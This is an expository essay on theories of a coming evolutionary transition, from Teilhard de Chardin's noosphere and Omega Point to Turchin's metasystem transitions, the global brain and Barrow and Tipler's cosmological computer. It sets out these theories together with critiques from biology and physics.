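# Teilhard's noosphere, Turchin's metasystem transitions and the idea of a coming phase change in evolution

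## What an evolutionary transition is meant to be

Over the last hundred years, some scientists, engineers and philosophers have argued that evolution occasionally produces new kinds of organisation as well as new species. In their account, molecules gave rise to living cells, cells to animals and plants, and animals to societies. These changes were few and large, and the same writers think another is under way, leading to an organisation made up of humans and their machines. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human thought to converge in a layer around the Earth, the noosphere. Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, expected people to connect their nervous systems directly and form a single global being. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen sees the internet as the beginning of a planetary nervous system, the global brain. Some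 writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to improve themselves until humans can no longer follow.

These authors take their vocabulary from biology, from control engineering and from physics, and the words have fairly exact meanings there.

### Selection and direction

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace made the theory of natural selection public in 1858. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry sets out: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect. Darwin's own example was the wolf. Wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which also have long legs. Many rounds of this process can build an organ as intricate as the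 eye, but none of the three conditions involves complexity, intelligence or size.

Selection need not even bring change. In a simple model a gene has two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q that add up to 1, and every individual carries two copies. Let D stand for the reproductive success of individuals with two copies of A, H for those with one of each, and R for those with two copies of a. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

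p′ = (Dp² + Hpq) / (Dp² + 2Hpq + Rq²)

In both of these examples, p and q start at 0.5. If D is 1, H is 0.9 and R is 0.8, p′ is about 0.53, and A keeps spreading until it has replaced its rival. If H is 1 while D and R are both 0.8, p′ is still 0.5. Selection acts in every generation, since the mixed carriers always do best, but p and q stay the same from one generation to the next.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that the theory of natural selection "speaks only of adaptation to local changing environments". The philosopher of biology Hugh Desmond, in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, illustrates the point with information processing. A better brain helps an animal respond to change, and perhaps it has helped nearly everywhere so far. That does not show that evolution tends towards better brains, because selection would act against the same ability if static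 environments became common, and nothing in the theory rules such environments out.

Gould argued that the rise from very simple organisms to whales, which a believer in progress may cite as evidence, needs no driving force. Life started at the lowest complexity a living thing can have, so a lineage at that level could stay there or become more complex, but it could not become simpler. If lineages change at random from such a start, the most complex organism alive will tend to become more complex over time. Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, even proposed that the modal, or most common, complexity of life has never changed. Thomas Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, accepts that there is an arrow of complexity in evolution but also sees it as a passive trend.

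Desmond thinks that this debunking goes too far. He argues that because environments vary across place and time, selection steadily tends to favour species that can exploit the variation. He states the law only for an idealised history, with effectively random environments and no permanent limits on what selection can build. Even if he is right, the trend would be towards making use of varied conditions, and it would take a separate argument to show that organisms tend to join into larger ones. Heylighen concedes in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that the belief in progressive evolution on which most such visions rest "receives surprisingly little support from the theory of evolution itself".

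Earlier biologists had proposed that evolution has a built-in direction. Orthogenesis, from the Greek for "straight" and "origin", was the hypothesis that an internal tendency carries organisms along a definite line of development regardless of selection. The Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli wrote in 1884 of an inner perfecting principle. Wilhelm Haacke coined the word "orthogenesis" in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it five years later with a book that drew on the colours of butterflies. Some proponents meant nothing mystical by it, only that physical limits restrict the variations open to a species. Biologists largely abandoned the idea in the twentieth century, after combining genetics with natural selection let them explain apparently linear trends without it. Teilhard kept a version of it. Anyone who rejects orthogenesis but still claims that a further transition must come has to propose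 another cause.

### Levels and control

The image of a ladder comes from a different part of biology. Textbooks arrange living nature by levels of organisation, where the things at each level are parts of things at the next: molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues and organs, organs make up an organism, and organisms live in groups and societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) traces the modern notion to biologists of the 1920s and 1930s such as Joseph Woodger, who held that the relations between parts need study at their own level. It also reports that no general definition of a level is widely accepted. Even the textbook scheme has exceptions. Blood, for example, is classed as a tissue but contains water and vitamins directly, not just as parts of cells.

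Forecasts of "the next level" raise the question of what comes above human society, which makes sense if all of nature forms a single series of levels. The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel make the more modest claim that levels exist only within a particular mechanism, such as the one behind spatial memory, and have to be worked out case by case. On their view, there may be no next level for humanity to reach.

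Theorists of hierarchy also distinguish levels of composition, in which lower levels are parts of higher ones, from levels of control, in which a higher level limits what the processes below it can do.

Control in this sense is a term from cybernetics, the study of steering and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. A room thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on when its sensor reads 18 °C and off when the room reaches 20 °C. Each action changes the temperature reading that determines the next action, a loop that engineers call feedback. A timer that lowers the setting to 16 °C every night adds a controller of the controller, because it acts on the heater only through the thermostat. The system can now follow a daily temperature cycle, which the thermostat alone could not do.

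Turchin built his theory on this kind of step. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, he and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn write it as "control of A = A′", where A is the activity at the old top level and A′ is the new activity of controlling it. They usually have many units in mind, such as the conscripts in an army, but they set the minimum at one, so the lone thermostat with its timer qualifies.

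A superorganism is a group of organisms that depend on one another so closely that the group behaves in some respects like a single organism. A honeybee colony is the usual example. The comparison of human society with a body is much older than the word. In the late nineteenth century the British philosopher Herbert Spencer listed what the two have in common: both grow, both become more complex as they do, their parts come to need each other more, and the whole far outlives its units. The main difference, he said, is that an animal's consciousness is concentrated in a small part of its body, while in a society consciousness is spread over all the members.

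The comparison also has a political history, which Heylighen recounts. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands rose against the other organs, the whole body would die. Defenders of the existing order have often used the same argument since. Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism, because people compete with and exploit each other as well as cooperate.

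### The phase change in physics

Some of these writers call the coming transition a phase change, or phase transition, which is a strong claim in physics. At ordinary pressure, water freezes at 0 °C. Each gram releases 334 joules of heat as it freezes, according to Navinder Singh's *Thermodynamical Phase transitions, the mean-field theories, and the renormalization (semi)group* (2014). The water also expands, which is why ice floats. The freezing point can be calculated from the free energy of each phase, a quantity that depends on temperature and pressure. The phase with the lowest free energy is the stable one. Ice and water have the same free energy at 0 °C, and just below that temperature ice has less.

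Physicists also know what to measure. Leo Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) defines the order parameter as the property that jumps when the phase changes. In boiling it is the density, and in a magnet it is the magnetisation. In freezing it can be the density again, or how regularly the molecules line up in a crystal. The jump can also shrink to zero, which makes the transition continuous. Iron's magnetisation, for example, falls gradually to zero as the metal is heated to 770 °C.

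Kadanoff points out that, strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition, a complication that people who borrow the term seldom mention. Physicists calculate the free energy by adding up a smooth term for every possible arrangement of the particles, and a finite sum of smooth terms is itself smooth. A true break requires infinitely many terms. The change in a real glass of water is extremely steep, and nobody can tell it from a jump because a single gram contains about 3 × 10²² molecules. In a small collection of molecules, the change is visibly gradual.

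Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a German complexity theorist, made a fairly specific attempt in the 1990s to apply this literally to society. He noted that complex systems tend to undergo a phase transition to a new level of organisation once they have enough components in fast enough communication. He put the number at about 10 billion, which was the number of neurons in a brain on the estimate he used, and the world's population was approaching it. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy, since the consensus had meanwhile moved to 100 billion neurons. I think a corrected count would still leave a deeper problem, because a physicist would also want some measurable property of world society that changes abruptly at the threshold, as density does in water.

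### Three meanings of "transition"

The word "transition" covers at least three different events in this literature. In the first, independent units become parts of a whole. This is the main sense in biology, where John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made "major transitions" a subject of research in 1995. In these transitions, units that once reproduced on their own come to reproduce only as parts of something larger. In the second, a new level of control appears, as in Turchin's definition. In the third, change accelerates without limit.

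In writing about AI, the transition usually means an acceleration. A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is the supposed runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The singularity, a term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous in 1993, is the point when technical change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows.

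In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula becomes infinite. The expression 1/(T − t) is 0.1 when ten years remain before the date T, 0.2 when five remain and 1 when one remains, and it has no finite value at T. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, never reaches such a point. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula with a singularity to world population, with the singularity in November 2026.

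Joining, control and acceleration can each occur without the others. The timer on the thermostat adds control without joining anything. Von Foerster's curve accelerates, but it describes only a growing number of separate people. Joining with almost no control is harder to find. Turchin and Joslyn come close with the first multicellular organisms, in which the mechanism of control was at first no more than whatever held the cells together. Heylighen's global brain shows how hard it is to keep the meanings separate. He writes that no person, organisation or machine controls it, but he also explains its rise by Turchin's transition to a higher level of control. He can reconcile the two by saying that control is spread over all the components, but then it takes some work to show that a new level has appeared. Evidence for a transition in one sense is also not evidence for a transition in another,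 so faster computers are no sign that people are ceasing to live and reproduce as independent beings.

### Four questions and a timeline

Four questions apply to every theory of this kind: what joins or comes under control, what drives the change, what comes next, and what evidence would count against the claim.

The account of how water freezes is complete. As water loses heat, its molecules join into a crystal and it becomes ice. Water that stayed liquid indefinitely at −5 °C and ordinary pressure, with a lump of ice floating in it, would count against the theory. (The lump is necessary because very pure water can stay liquid well below zero if nothing starts a crystal.) The account of the origin of animals is less exact but still usable. Cells joined, selection is the proposed driver, and the outcome is an organism whose cells no longer reproduce independently. A supposed organism whose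 cells all went on living and breeding separately would not have made the transition. Forecasts about humanity are harder to test, because the event is unfinished and there is only one Earth on which to observe it. An author who gives neither a date nor a measurable threshold can always say that the transition needs more time.

The earliest of the main works is a 1923 essay by Teilhard. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky gave "noosphere" a different meaning, closer to geology. The British physicist Peter Russell coined "global brain" in 1982, and Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen later tried to turn that phrase into a working model of the web. The most recent works include papers by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey on whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual, a unit on which selection acts as a whole. The last column of the table gives the dominant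 meaning of "transition" in each work, though several works mix meanings.

| Year | Author | Work | Dominant meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Teilhard de Chardin | "Hominization" | Joining |
| 1944 | Vernadsky | "Some Words on the Noosphere" | Control, of the biosphere by human reason |
| 1955 | Teilhard de Chardin | *The Phenomenon of Man* (French edition, after his death) | Joining |
| 1960 | von Foerster and colleagues | "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" | Acceleration |
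| 1965 | Good | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Acceleration |
| 1977 | Turchin | *The Phenomenon of Science* | Control |
| 1982 | Russell | *The Awakening Earth* | Joining |
| 1993 | Vinge | "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Acceleration |
| 1995 | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry | *The Major Transitions in Evolution* | Joining |
| 1996 | Heylighen and Bollen | "The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain" | Control, with joining |
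| 2015 | Szathmáry | "Toward Major Evolutionary Transitions Theory 2.0" | Joining |
| 2023–2026 | Rainey and colleagues | Papers on humans and AI as one evolutionary individual | Joining |

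## Teilhard de Chardin's noosphere, 1923–1955

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was born in France in 1881. He became a Jesuit priest in 1911, trained as a palaeontologist in Paris and spent much of his working life in China, where he was on the team that excavated Peking Man, an early human then called *Sinanthropus*. His superiors let him publish on fossils but forbade him to publish his main philosophical works, which they thought conflicted with Catholic doctrine. A few shorter essays appeared in a Catholic scientific journal. He died in New York on Easter Sunday 1955, and *The Phenomenon of Man* came out in France later that year and became a bestseller. George Riggan's *A Selected Bibliography of the Works of Teilhard de Chardin* lists further volumes from 1956 and 1957.

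### A word from Paris

The idea of the "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, began as an answer to a problem in classification. In *Hominization*, Teilhard de Chardin (1923) points out that, judged by their bones, humans are just one family of primates and differ less from the apes than seals do from the other carnivores. Yet no other large animal has spread so far or changed the Earth so much. He explained the mismatch by tools. Other animals' tools are parts of their bodies, like the forelimbs a mole digs with, so an animal that needs a new tool has to evolve a new limb. A human can pick up a spade and put it down again. Humanity therefore diversifies by making new equipment rather than by branching into new species as other groups do, and anatomists don't count equipment when they classify animals.

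No zoological rank suited humanity, so Teilhard assigned it its own layer of the planet. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had introduced the word "biosphere" for the Earth's layer of living things. Teilhard added a sphere above it, consisting of reflection, conscious invention and "the conscious unity of souls". He already regarded railways, the press and the wireless as the beginnings of a nervous system for humanity.

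Teilhard developed the idea of the noosphere in conversation with Édouard Le Roy, a mathematician and philosopher who had succeeded Henri Bergson at the Collège de France. He took the term "conspiration" from Le Roy, meaning the capacity of many minds to unite through language and other links. Vladimir Vernadsky was also in Paris in those years and lectured on geochemistry at the Sorbonne. Le Roy used "noosphere" in his own lectures in 1927, and Vernadsky later credited him with the idea, adding that Le Roy had reached it together with Teilhard. Teilhard claimed the name as his own, and his essay is dated 6 May 1923. However, the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition of Teilhard's book, dated the coinage to 1925.

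Vernadsky used the word differently. In "Some Words on the Noosphere" he described humanity as a geological force, citing as evidence that people were producing metallic aluminium, which hardly occurs in nature, in any quantity they wanted. His noosphere is the latest state of the biosphere, and a geochemist can measure it in tonnes. He also remarked that thought is not a form of energy, and left open how it can change material processes. Teilhard's noosphere consists of the minds themselves, and he tried to explain how thought and energy are related. In the line-by-line commentary *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, Vidal (2021) calls Vernadsky's version secular and materialist, and infers that the idea does not need Teilhard's religion.

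### The argument of *The Phenomenon of Man*

The book is hard to interpret. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi complained in a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm. Its harshest critic, the British immunologist Peter Medawar, gave one of the clearest short accounts of its reasoning in his 1961 review for the journal *Mind*, *The Phenomenon of Man*, which shares the book's title.

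Teilhard de Chardin (1955) wanted readers to take *The Phenomenon of Man* as science. He assumes that nothing can appear at a late stage of evolution that did not already exist earlier in some obscure form. Because humans are conscious, he concludes that some rudiment of consciousness must exist in every particle of matter. He calls this inner side of things the "within", and the side that physicists and chemists study the "without". His only observation here is human experience, from which he extrapolates back to the atom.

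The premise is false of many properties. A single water molecule is neither liquid nor solid, but a large number of them together can be either. A defender can answer that consciousness is a special case, because physicists can explain why water flows from the behaviour of its molecules, while nobody has explained why anyone feels pain from the behaviour of neurons. This is a serious argument, and some philosophers still hold that all matter has a mental side, but it gives no reason to think that matter is developing in a particular direction.

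Teilhard derives the movement from a theory of energy. Tangential energy, the energy physicists measure, links a particle to others of its own kind. Radial energy draws the particle towards greater complexity and a firmer centre. He held that all energy is psychic in nature, but the first English translation printed "physical" instead, which reversed the claim. He proposed no unit for radial energy and no rule for converting one kind into the other.

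Teilhard moves from radial energy to his law of complexity-consciousness, according to which things become more conscious as they become more complex and more centred. He states it most fully in *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1951). He claims there that matter, left to itself for long enough and subject to chance, arranges itself in ever more complex groupings with ever deeper consciousness, and that this process speeds up once it has begun. He ranks this tendency with gravitation and entropy. He suggests measuring it in living things by the growth and concentration of the nervous system, which gives a line from the vertebrates through the mammals and primates to humans. Palaeontologists can observe that brains grew in these lineages, but Teilhard is extrapolating when he treats that growth as expressing a tendency of matter as a whole.

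The rise is gradual, but Teilhard thinks it produces sudden changes of state, which he calls critical points. The most important are the origin of life and the origin of reflection, when an animal that knows becomes one that knows it knows. He compares reflection to boiling. In his account, the "psychical temperature" of living things had risen for more than 500 million years, and in some ape of the late Tertiary a few more calories were enough to turn consciousness back on itself, though the body hardly changed. Teilhard writes in *The Phenomenon of Man* that the Earth then "gets a new skin". He names no quantity that jumps at reflection, as density does in boiling, so the comparison illustrates his claim but provides no way to test it.

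Teilhard then contrasts humans with earlier lineages, which branched and drifted apart. Humans also spread and began to form distinct populations, but migration and intermarriage kept them one species, and ideas crossed borders even more easily than people did. Because the Earth's surface is closed, groups that spread out meet again, whereas on an endless plain they could move apart for ever. Teilhard pictures a wave that enters a sphere at the south pole, spreads freely as far as the equator, and then has less and less space. In 1951 he wrote that humanity had just crossed the equator and that the pressure would force it to organise. This is planetisation, the drawing together of humanity into one organised whole. In a footnote, he doubts whether life would have developed at all on a limitless surface, without this pressure.

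Teilhard argues that humanity's convergence must end at a point, which he calls the Omega Point. He reasons that if consciousness rises with complexity, a united humanity should reach a supreme consciousness. He insists that people will not dissolve in it, but will join centre to centre, through love, and each become more of a person. He adds that Omega already exists and attracts souls to itself, a claim that the study of fossils could not establish. By this stage he is writing theology, and he does so more openly in the epilogue, listed in the 1959 English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man* as "The Christian Phenomenon", where he connects Omega with Christ.

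### The organs of humanity

In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay of January 1947, Teilhard de Chardin leaves out the two energies, treats humanity as an organism and analyses its anatomy. A fellow Jesuit, Pierre Charles, attached a note assuring readers that the essay did not replace the theological account of human destiny. Vidal reads the note as protection against religious critics.

Teilhard begins with the organ of heredity. A baby born today is as helpless as a newborn *Sinanthropus*, because civilisation has not altered our chromosomes. The biologist Jean Rostand had concluded that human progress was biologically precarious. Teilhard replies that the inheritance has moved outside the body, into language, schools, libraries and law. Some animals already depend on teaching. A baboon raised in captivity blunders when released, while a young otter swims at once. In humans, he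 argues, the taught inheritance has become the main one. Vidal equates this with what biologists now call dual inheritance, the theory that genes and culture are two interacting channels of transmission. This argument is the strongest part of the essay, though Teilhard overstates it when he claims that education preserves knowledge infallibly, since people have lost whole languages.

Teilhard traces the noosphere's mechanical organ back to the spade. Somebody invents a tool, but soon everyone owns it, and each new machine depends on the machines that already exist. He gives the locomotive, the dynamo and the radio as examples. He concludes that all the machines on Earth tend to form a single organised mechanism around the planet.

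In the cerebral organ he includes radio and television, which link people, and the "astonishing electronic computers", with their hundreds of thousands of signals a second. ENIAC had made its public debut only eleven months before. Teilhard expects computers to take over tedious mental work, speed up thought and so revolutionize research. They serve a brain whose thinking units are people, and he does not consider a machine that thinks better than its makers or one that designs its successor. Vidal finds him prescient for putting networks and computers in one paragraph, but notes that he never connected them and foresaw their effect only on research.

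Teilhard recognises that the comparison with a brain is weakest where it equates people, who think, with neurons, which do not. He also concedes that no superhuman centre of consciousness has appeared that stands to human minds as the "I" stands to brain cells. For the present, he claims only that people thinking together produce ideas, such as the atom or evolution, that none of them could have produced alone. Vidal adds that a large number of parts is not enough to support the comparison, since the parts also need the right connections. But he points out that such an analogy can become truer because people act on it. Tim Berners-Lee, for example, had the brain's free association of ideas in mind when he designed the World Wide Web.

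Teilhard extended his view of society as an organism to unemployment. He found it "reassuring" that machines were putting tens of millions of people out of work. Nervous systems evolved, he says, as bodies made routine functions automatic and freed energy for higher ones, and society was now doing the same. Pushing the unemployed back into the machine would be "a biological absurdity". Their energy should go into research, which he expected to become humanity's principal function. Vidal cites a UNESCO count of 8.8 million full-time researchers in 2018, up from hundreds of thousands in Teilhard's day but still fewer than one person in 800. The biology doesn't explain how a dismissed factory worker would become a researcher, or who would support her in the meantime. Teilhard called this problem vital in 1951 but declined to discuss it.

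The essay ends by forecasting that the two power blocs of 1947 would merge, one way or another. A general sympathy would spread through humanity, and telepathy might become normal. Eventually, perhaps in several million years, humanity would become "psychically centered upon itself".

### A diagram with two critical points

The 1951 essay contains a diagram shaped like a plant. Overlapping scales on the stem represent branches of fossil humans, with Java and Peking Man on one side and the Neanderthals on another. Above the stem, *Homo sapiens* forms a flower head whose petals curl inwards. Teilhard marks a point r at the bottom, where individuals began to reflect, and a point R at the top, where humanity as a whole would reflect on itself. He labels R conjectural.

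Teilhard has more evidence for r than for the other letter, although the two look symmetrical. There are fossils on either side of r, apes below and humans above, and he has a reasonable explanation for the gap between them, which is that the first members of any new group are few and so seldom leave remains. He has no such evidence for anything above the present day. He admits that he is like a zoologist with a single, immature specimen, since Earth is the only noosphere anyone can observe.

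Describing history as plant growth also leads Teilhard to treat a colonial catastrophe as part of the normal development of a species. In his account, the outermost scales drop off as *Homo sapiens* expands, and a footnote gives the Tasmanians as a recent example. British colonisation destroyed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal population in the nineteenth century, and the survivors' descendants live there now.

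To defend R he eliminates the alternatives. Humanity might decline with age, as other lineages seem to do, but he replies that ageing is known only from divergent side branches, whereas humanity is the leading shoot and converges. Humanity might also end at its height, like a rocket. He rejects this on the psychological ground that humans now direct their own evolution and will continue only if they want to. The man of tomorrow, he writes, will lie down and sleep on heaps of wheat, coal and uranium if he loses his taste for going further. He argues that nobody could keep that taste in a universe that was going to erase every trace of thought. He therefore excludes total extinction as "biologically unviable", which leaves only a transformation at R.

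The psychology is doubtful, since plenty of people who expect the Sun to burn out still raise children and write books. Even if it is right, people need only believe that something of their work will last, and a false belief would motivate them as well as a true one. How the universe ends does not follow from what people must believe to keep working. Teilhard grants that he cannot prove the point but expects general agreement on it some day. Medawar opened his review with several statements from the book, including one that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it seems vitally necessary to us. The French biologist Jacques Monod later described most religion and philosophy as a long effort to deny that humanity is an accident, and Teilhard was among his targets.

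### Medawar, Simpson and the replies

Medawar's most damaging charge is that Teilhard uses "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority these words have in physics. Teilhard claims that complexity grows in geometrical progression, but nobody has a single scale for measuring it, and he has already called the earliest cells infinitely complex. Medawar thinks the respectable idea behind radial energy is information, in the sense that a fertilised human egg carries richer instructions than a bacterium, but he considers it a conceit to call that information consciousness.

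Vidal calls Teilhard's notion of spiritual energy scientifically problematic, "to say the least", and proposes a secular reading in which machines free people from physical labour and leave them more time to create. This keeps Teilhard's account of society but drops his claims about physics. A bolder defence would tie consciousness to a particular kind of complexity rather than to complexity in general. Vidal cites the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who found that the neural processes behind conscious experience are both highly integrated and highly differentiated. A law of that sort might be testable. It would also be much narrower than Teilhard's, because the quantity of neural tissue is not enough to explain consciousness. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it stay conscious. Researchers would then have to find out whether the world's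 population and its cables have the right kind of organisation.

A. Kenny, then a Catholic priest, objected to the "within" itself. According to *Science Survey*, a column that followed the Catholic debate over the book, Kenny argued that Teilhard attacked Descartes's conclusions but kept his assumptions. Descartes had divided the world into minds and extended matter. Teilhard reunites them in every particle, but he still pictures the mind as an inside hidden behind an outside. A philosopher who thinks that "mind" refers to what living creatures can do has no reason to look for it in an atom.

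Medawar is most sarcastic about Teilhard's claim that evolution has a direction. Teilhard finds a trend towards bigger brains in every lineage except, Medawar says, "in those in which it does not occur". In Medawar's account, Teilhard excludes plants because they have no nerves, and has trouble accounting for insects. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, a friend of Teilhard's, used fossils to make the same objection. The horse had been the textbook case of orthogenesis, or evolution in a straight line, from a small animal with several toes to a large one with a single toe. Simpson showed that the horse family had many branches, some of which became smaller. In a 1960 review for *Scientific American*, he also objected that Teilhard's religious conclusions rested on religious premises, although Teilhard presented the book as science.

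Teilhard's best answer is that chance and direction are compatible, just as a gambler with loaded dice still throws at random. In the 1951 essay he argues that matter must be biased towards complexity, because chance could never have started the increase in complexity in matter without this bias. Gould's later argument about the minimum complexity of life shows why this fails, since complexity can increase without any such bias. Vidal, who sympathises with the project, calls the belief in orthogenesis outdated.

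Teilhard does offer a mechanism for human evolution, so the complaint that he has none is only half right. Medawar says that Teilhard smuggles a vital force into genetics, but also that he accepts trial and error on an enormous scale. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, the sequel to the 1947 essay, Teilhard grants that the neo-Darwinians are probably right about everything before humans. He now says that purpose enters evolution with us, because we invent things deliberately and teach them to one another. That mechanism exists and needs no radial energy. Vidal develops it, arguing that cultures can converge much faster than species evolve because ideas spread between people of the same generation, while genes pass only to the next.

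But the power to invent does not explain why groups should merge. They can also use it to fight, and Teilhard had lived through two world wars. In his 1947 essay, he explains the merging in a parenthetical phrase, where he writes that a group gains a biological advantage from its greater cohesion. Vidal observes that this phrase contains a whole research programme. Most biologists dismissed selection between groups in 1966, and others revived the idea through long and careful work.

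In *This View of Life* (2019), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson partly defends Teilhard. Wilson thinks he was right that humans are one more species and also the start of a new evolutionary process, which runs on culture. Where groups compete, those whose members cooperate tend to win, and over time the scale of cooperation can grow from bands to nations. Wilson does not think cooperation is guaranteed to extend to all of humanity. Selection between groups requires rival groups, and a united humanity would have no rival. He therefore argues that people must deliberately choose practices that work for the whole Earth, rather than expect evolution to unite them as Teilhard did.

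Simpson also disagreed with Teilhard about the individual. In a 1941 article he attacked the totalitarian idea that persons exist for the sake of a social organism. Teilhard replied in 1947 that everything starts from the individual but finds its fulfilment at a higher level. He recognised the danger that people who join together may end up like meshing gear-wheels, but trusted that union through sympathy, as between lovers or in a good team, would make them freer. However, people can usually leave a lover or a team, while nobody could leave the only organisation on a closed planet, and Teilhard offers no safeguard except the sympathy itself.

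### What survives without the law

Most of Teilhard's observations do not depend on complexity-consciousness. His predictions lean on it heavily.

| Step | Kind of claim | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Every particle has a "within" | Extrapolation from human experience | Possible, but implies no direction |
| Radial energy drives matter towards complexity | Extrapolation | Falls |
| Brains grew larger in some lineages | Observation | Stands |
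| Reflection arose at a critical point | Observation that humans reflect, extrapolation that the change was sudden | Stands as a question for research |
| Humans stayed one species, with an external inheritance and a world network | Observation | Stands |
| Planetisation must continue | Extrapolation | Becomes one possible future |
| Humanity will become conscious as a whole | Extrapolation | Falls |
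| The Omega Point exists and is Christ | Theology | A matter of faith |

Teilhard attached a checkable claim to planetisation. In 1951 he asked whether a crowded species might respond by multiplying less, and concluded that it clearly did not, since humanity had never been more prolific. But world population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, and the United Nations expects the total to peak in the 2080s. Teilhard also argued that pressure would rise because each person could reach ever more of the others, and such contact has grown even further than he described. But people in contact can still be hostile to each other, and without his law that consciousness increases with complexity, nothing in his argument explains how a dense network would become a mind.

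Teilhard's argument for Omega has a problem even if the law of complexity-consciousness is accepted. The law works by joining many things into one, and Teilhard notes in the 1947 essay that a fully united humanity would have nothing left to join with unless it met other thinking planets. The law would then "have ceased to operate", as he puts it. He gets from there to Omega by arguing that a conscious species would refuse to accept that all its labour ends in nothing.

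## How Teilhard's ideas reached transhumanists and the Church's debate on AI

Transhumanists want people to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and many expect humans to develop into something more capable. Much of this resembles Teilhard's thought, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced them. Other writers were already connecting evolution with machines in the 1920s, while his superiors kept most of his philosophy out of print. His influence is clear only where a later author names him and says which ideas came from him.

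### Julian Huxley

Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, met Teilhard in Paris in 1946. Huxley had been writing about progress in evolution for years, and ended his 1942 textbook *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* with a chapter on it. Teilhard borrowed his remark that man is evolution become conscious of itself, and credited him for it in *The Phenomenon of Man*. The two men reached similar views separately and then encouraged each other.

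In his introduction to the 1959 English edition, Huxley accepted that human evolution now happens mainly through culture, and that humanity converges whereas other groups of animals branch apart. Like Teilhard, he even inferred that all matter has some potential for mind. But he could not follow Teilhard in reconciling the supernatural parts of Christianity with evolution. He also found the account of Omega unclear, and thought Teilhard came close to treating impersonal parts of reality as a person.

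Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" had appeared two years earlier, and he had used the word in a lecture in 1951. He used it to mean that the human species could transcend itself while remaining human, chiefly by studying its own possibilities and improving people's living conditions. He hardly mentioned machines. He ended the essay by predicting an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking Man's. The comparison may allude to his friend Teilhard, but the fossil was famous enough for Huxley to have thought of it independently.

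In an essay collected in *The Future of Man*, Teilhard wrote of a "Trans-Human" stage, which humanity would reach by passing out of its material form. Huxley's transhumanism involves no such departure, despite the similar word. The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, equates Teilhard's stage with what transhumanists call the posthuman.

### Barrow and Tipler's computer at the end of time

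The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler borrowed most clearly from Teilhard. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), they discussed him by name and used his term "Omega Point" for the final state of the universe. They also proposed the Final Anthropic Principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. Tipler later defended the principle by arguing that it is beautiful and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be true than ugly ones. Steinhart calls this argument very weak.

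To live for ever, a mind needs to have an unlimited number of thoughts, which it could do in a limited number of years if it thought ever faster. Barrow and Tipler looked for the energy to do this in a universe that stops expanding and collapses in a Big Crunch.

A rough version of the calculation goes as follows. Let R be the size of the universe. Erasing one bit of memory costs a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to temperature, and the temperature of the radiation filling space rises as 1/R during the collapse. Each step of thought therefore becomes more expensive. However, a universe that collapses at different speeds in different directions also heats up unevenly, and a machine can run on the differences, as an engine runs on the difference between its boiler and the outside air. The density of this energy, called shear energy, rises roughly as 1/R⁶. The volume shrinks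 as R³, so the total rises as 1/R³. Dividing by the cost of a bit gives the number of bits N that the energy could pay for:

N ∝ (1/R³) / (1/R) = 1/R²

Each time the universe halves in size, the available energy is enough for four times as many bits. The universe shrinks to zero size in a finite time, and the number of bits grows without limit before then. The calculation assumes that life can use a constant share of the energy and that some kind of machinery survives at any temperature.

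The scheme also requires the universe to recollapse. Signals must be able to cross it repeatedly until the end, or the parts of the computer could no longer communicate. Life must also eventually be everywhere. In Barrow and Tipler's account, it spreads from Earth and fills half the universe at about the time the collapse begins.

Tipler went further on his own in a 1988 article and in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He regarded a person as a program running on a body. A computer of unlimited power could run every possible human program, including those of everyone who has died, and Tipler identified this with the resurrection. Apart from the name and the hope, his theory has little in common with Teilhard's. Teilhard thought that minds converge because they are crowded together on a closed globe, and Steinhart points out that Teilhard considered expansion through space a dead end. Steinhart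 also thinks that Teilhard would have rejected a resurrection on future machines, since every material machine has limits.

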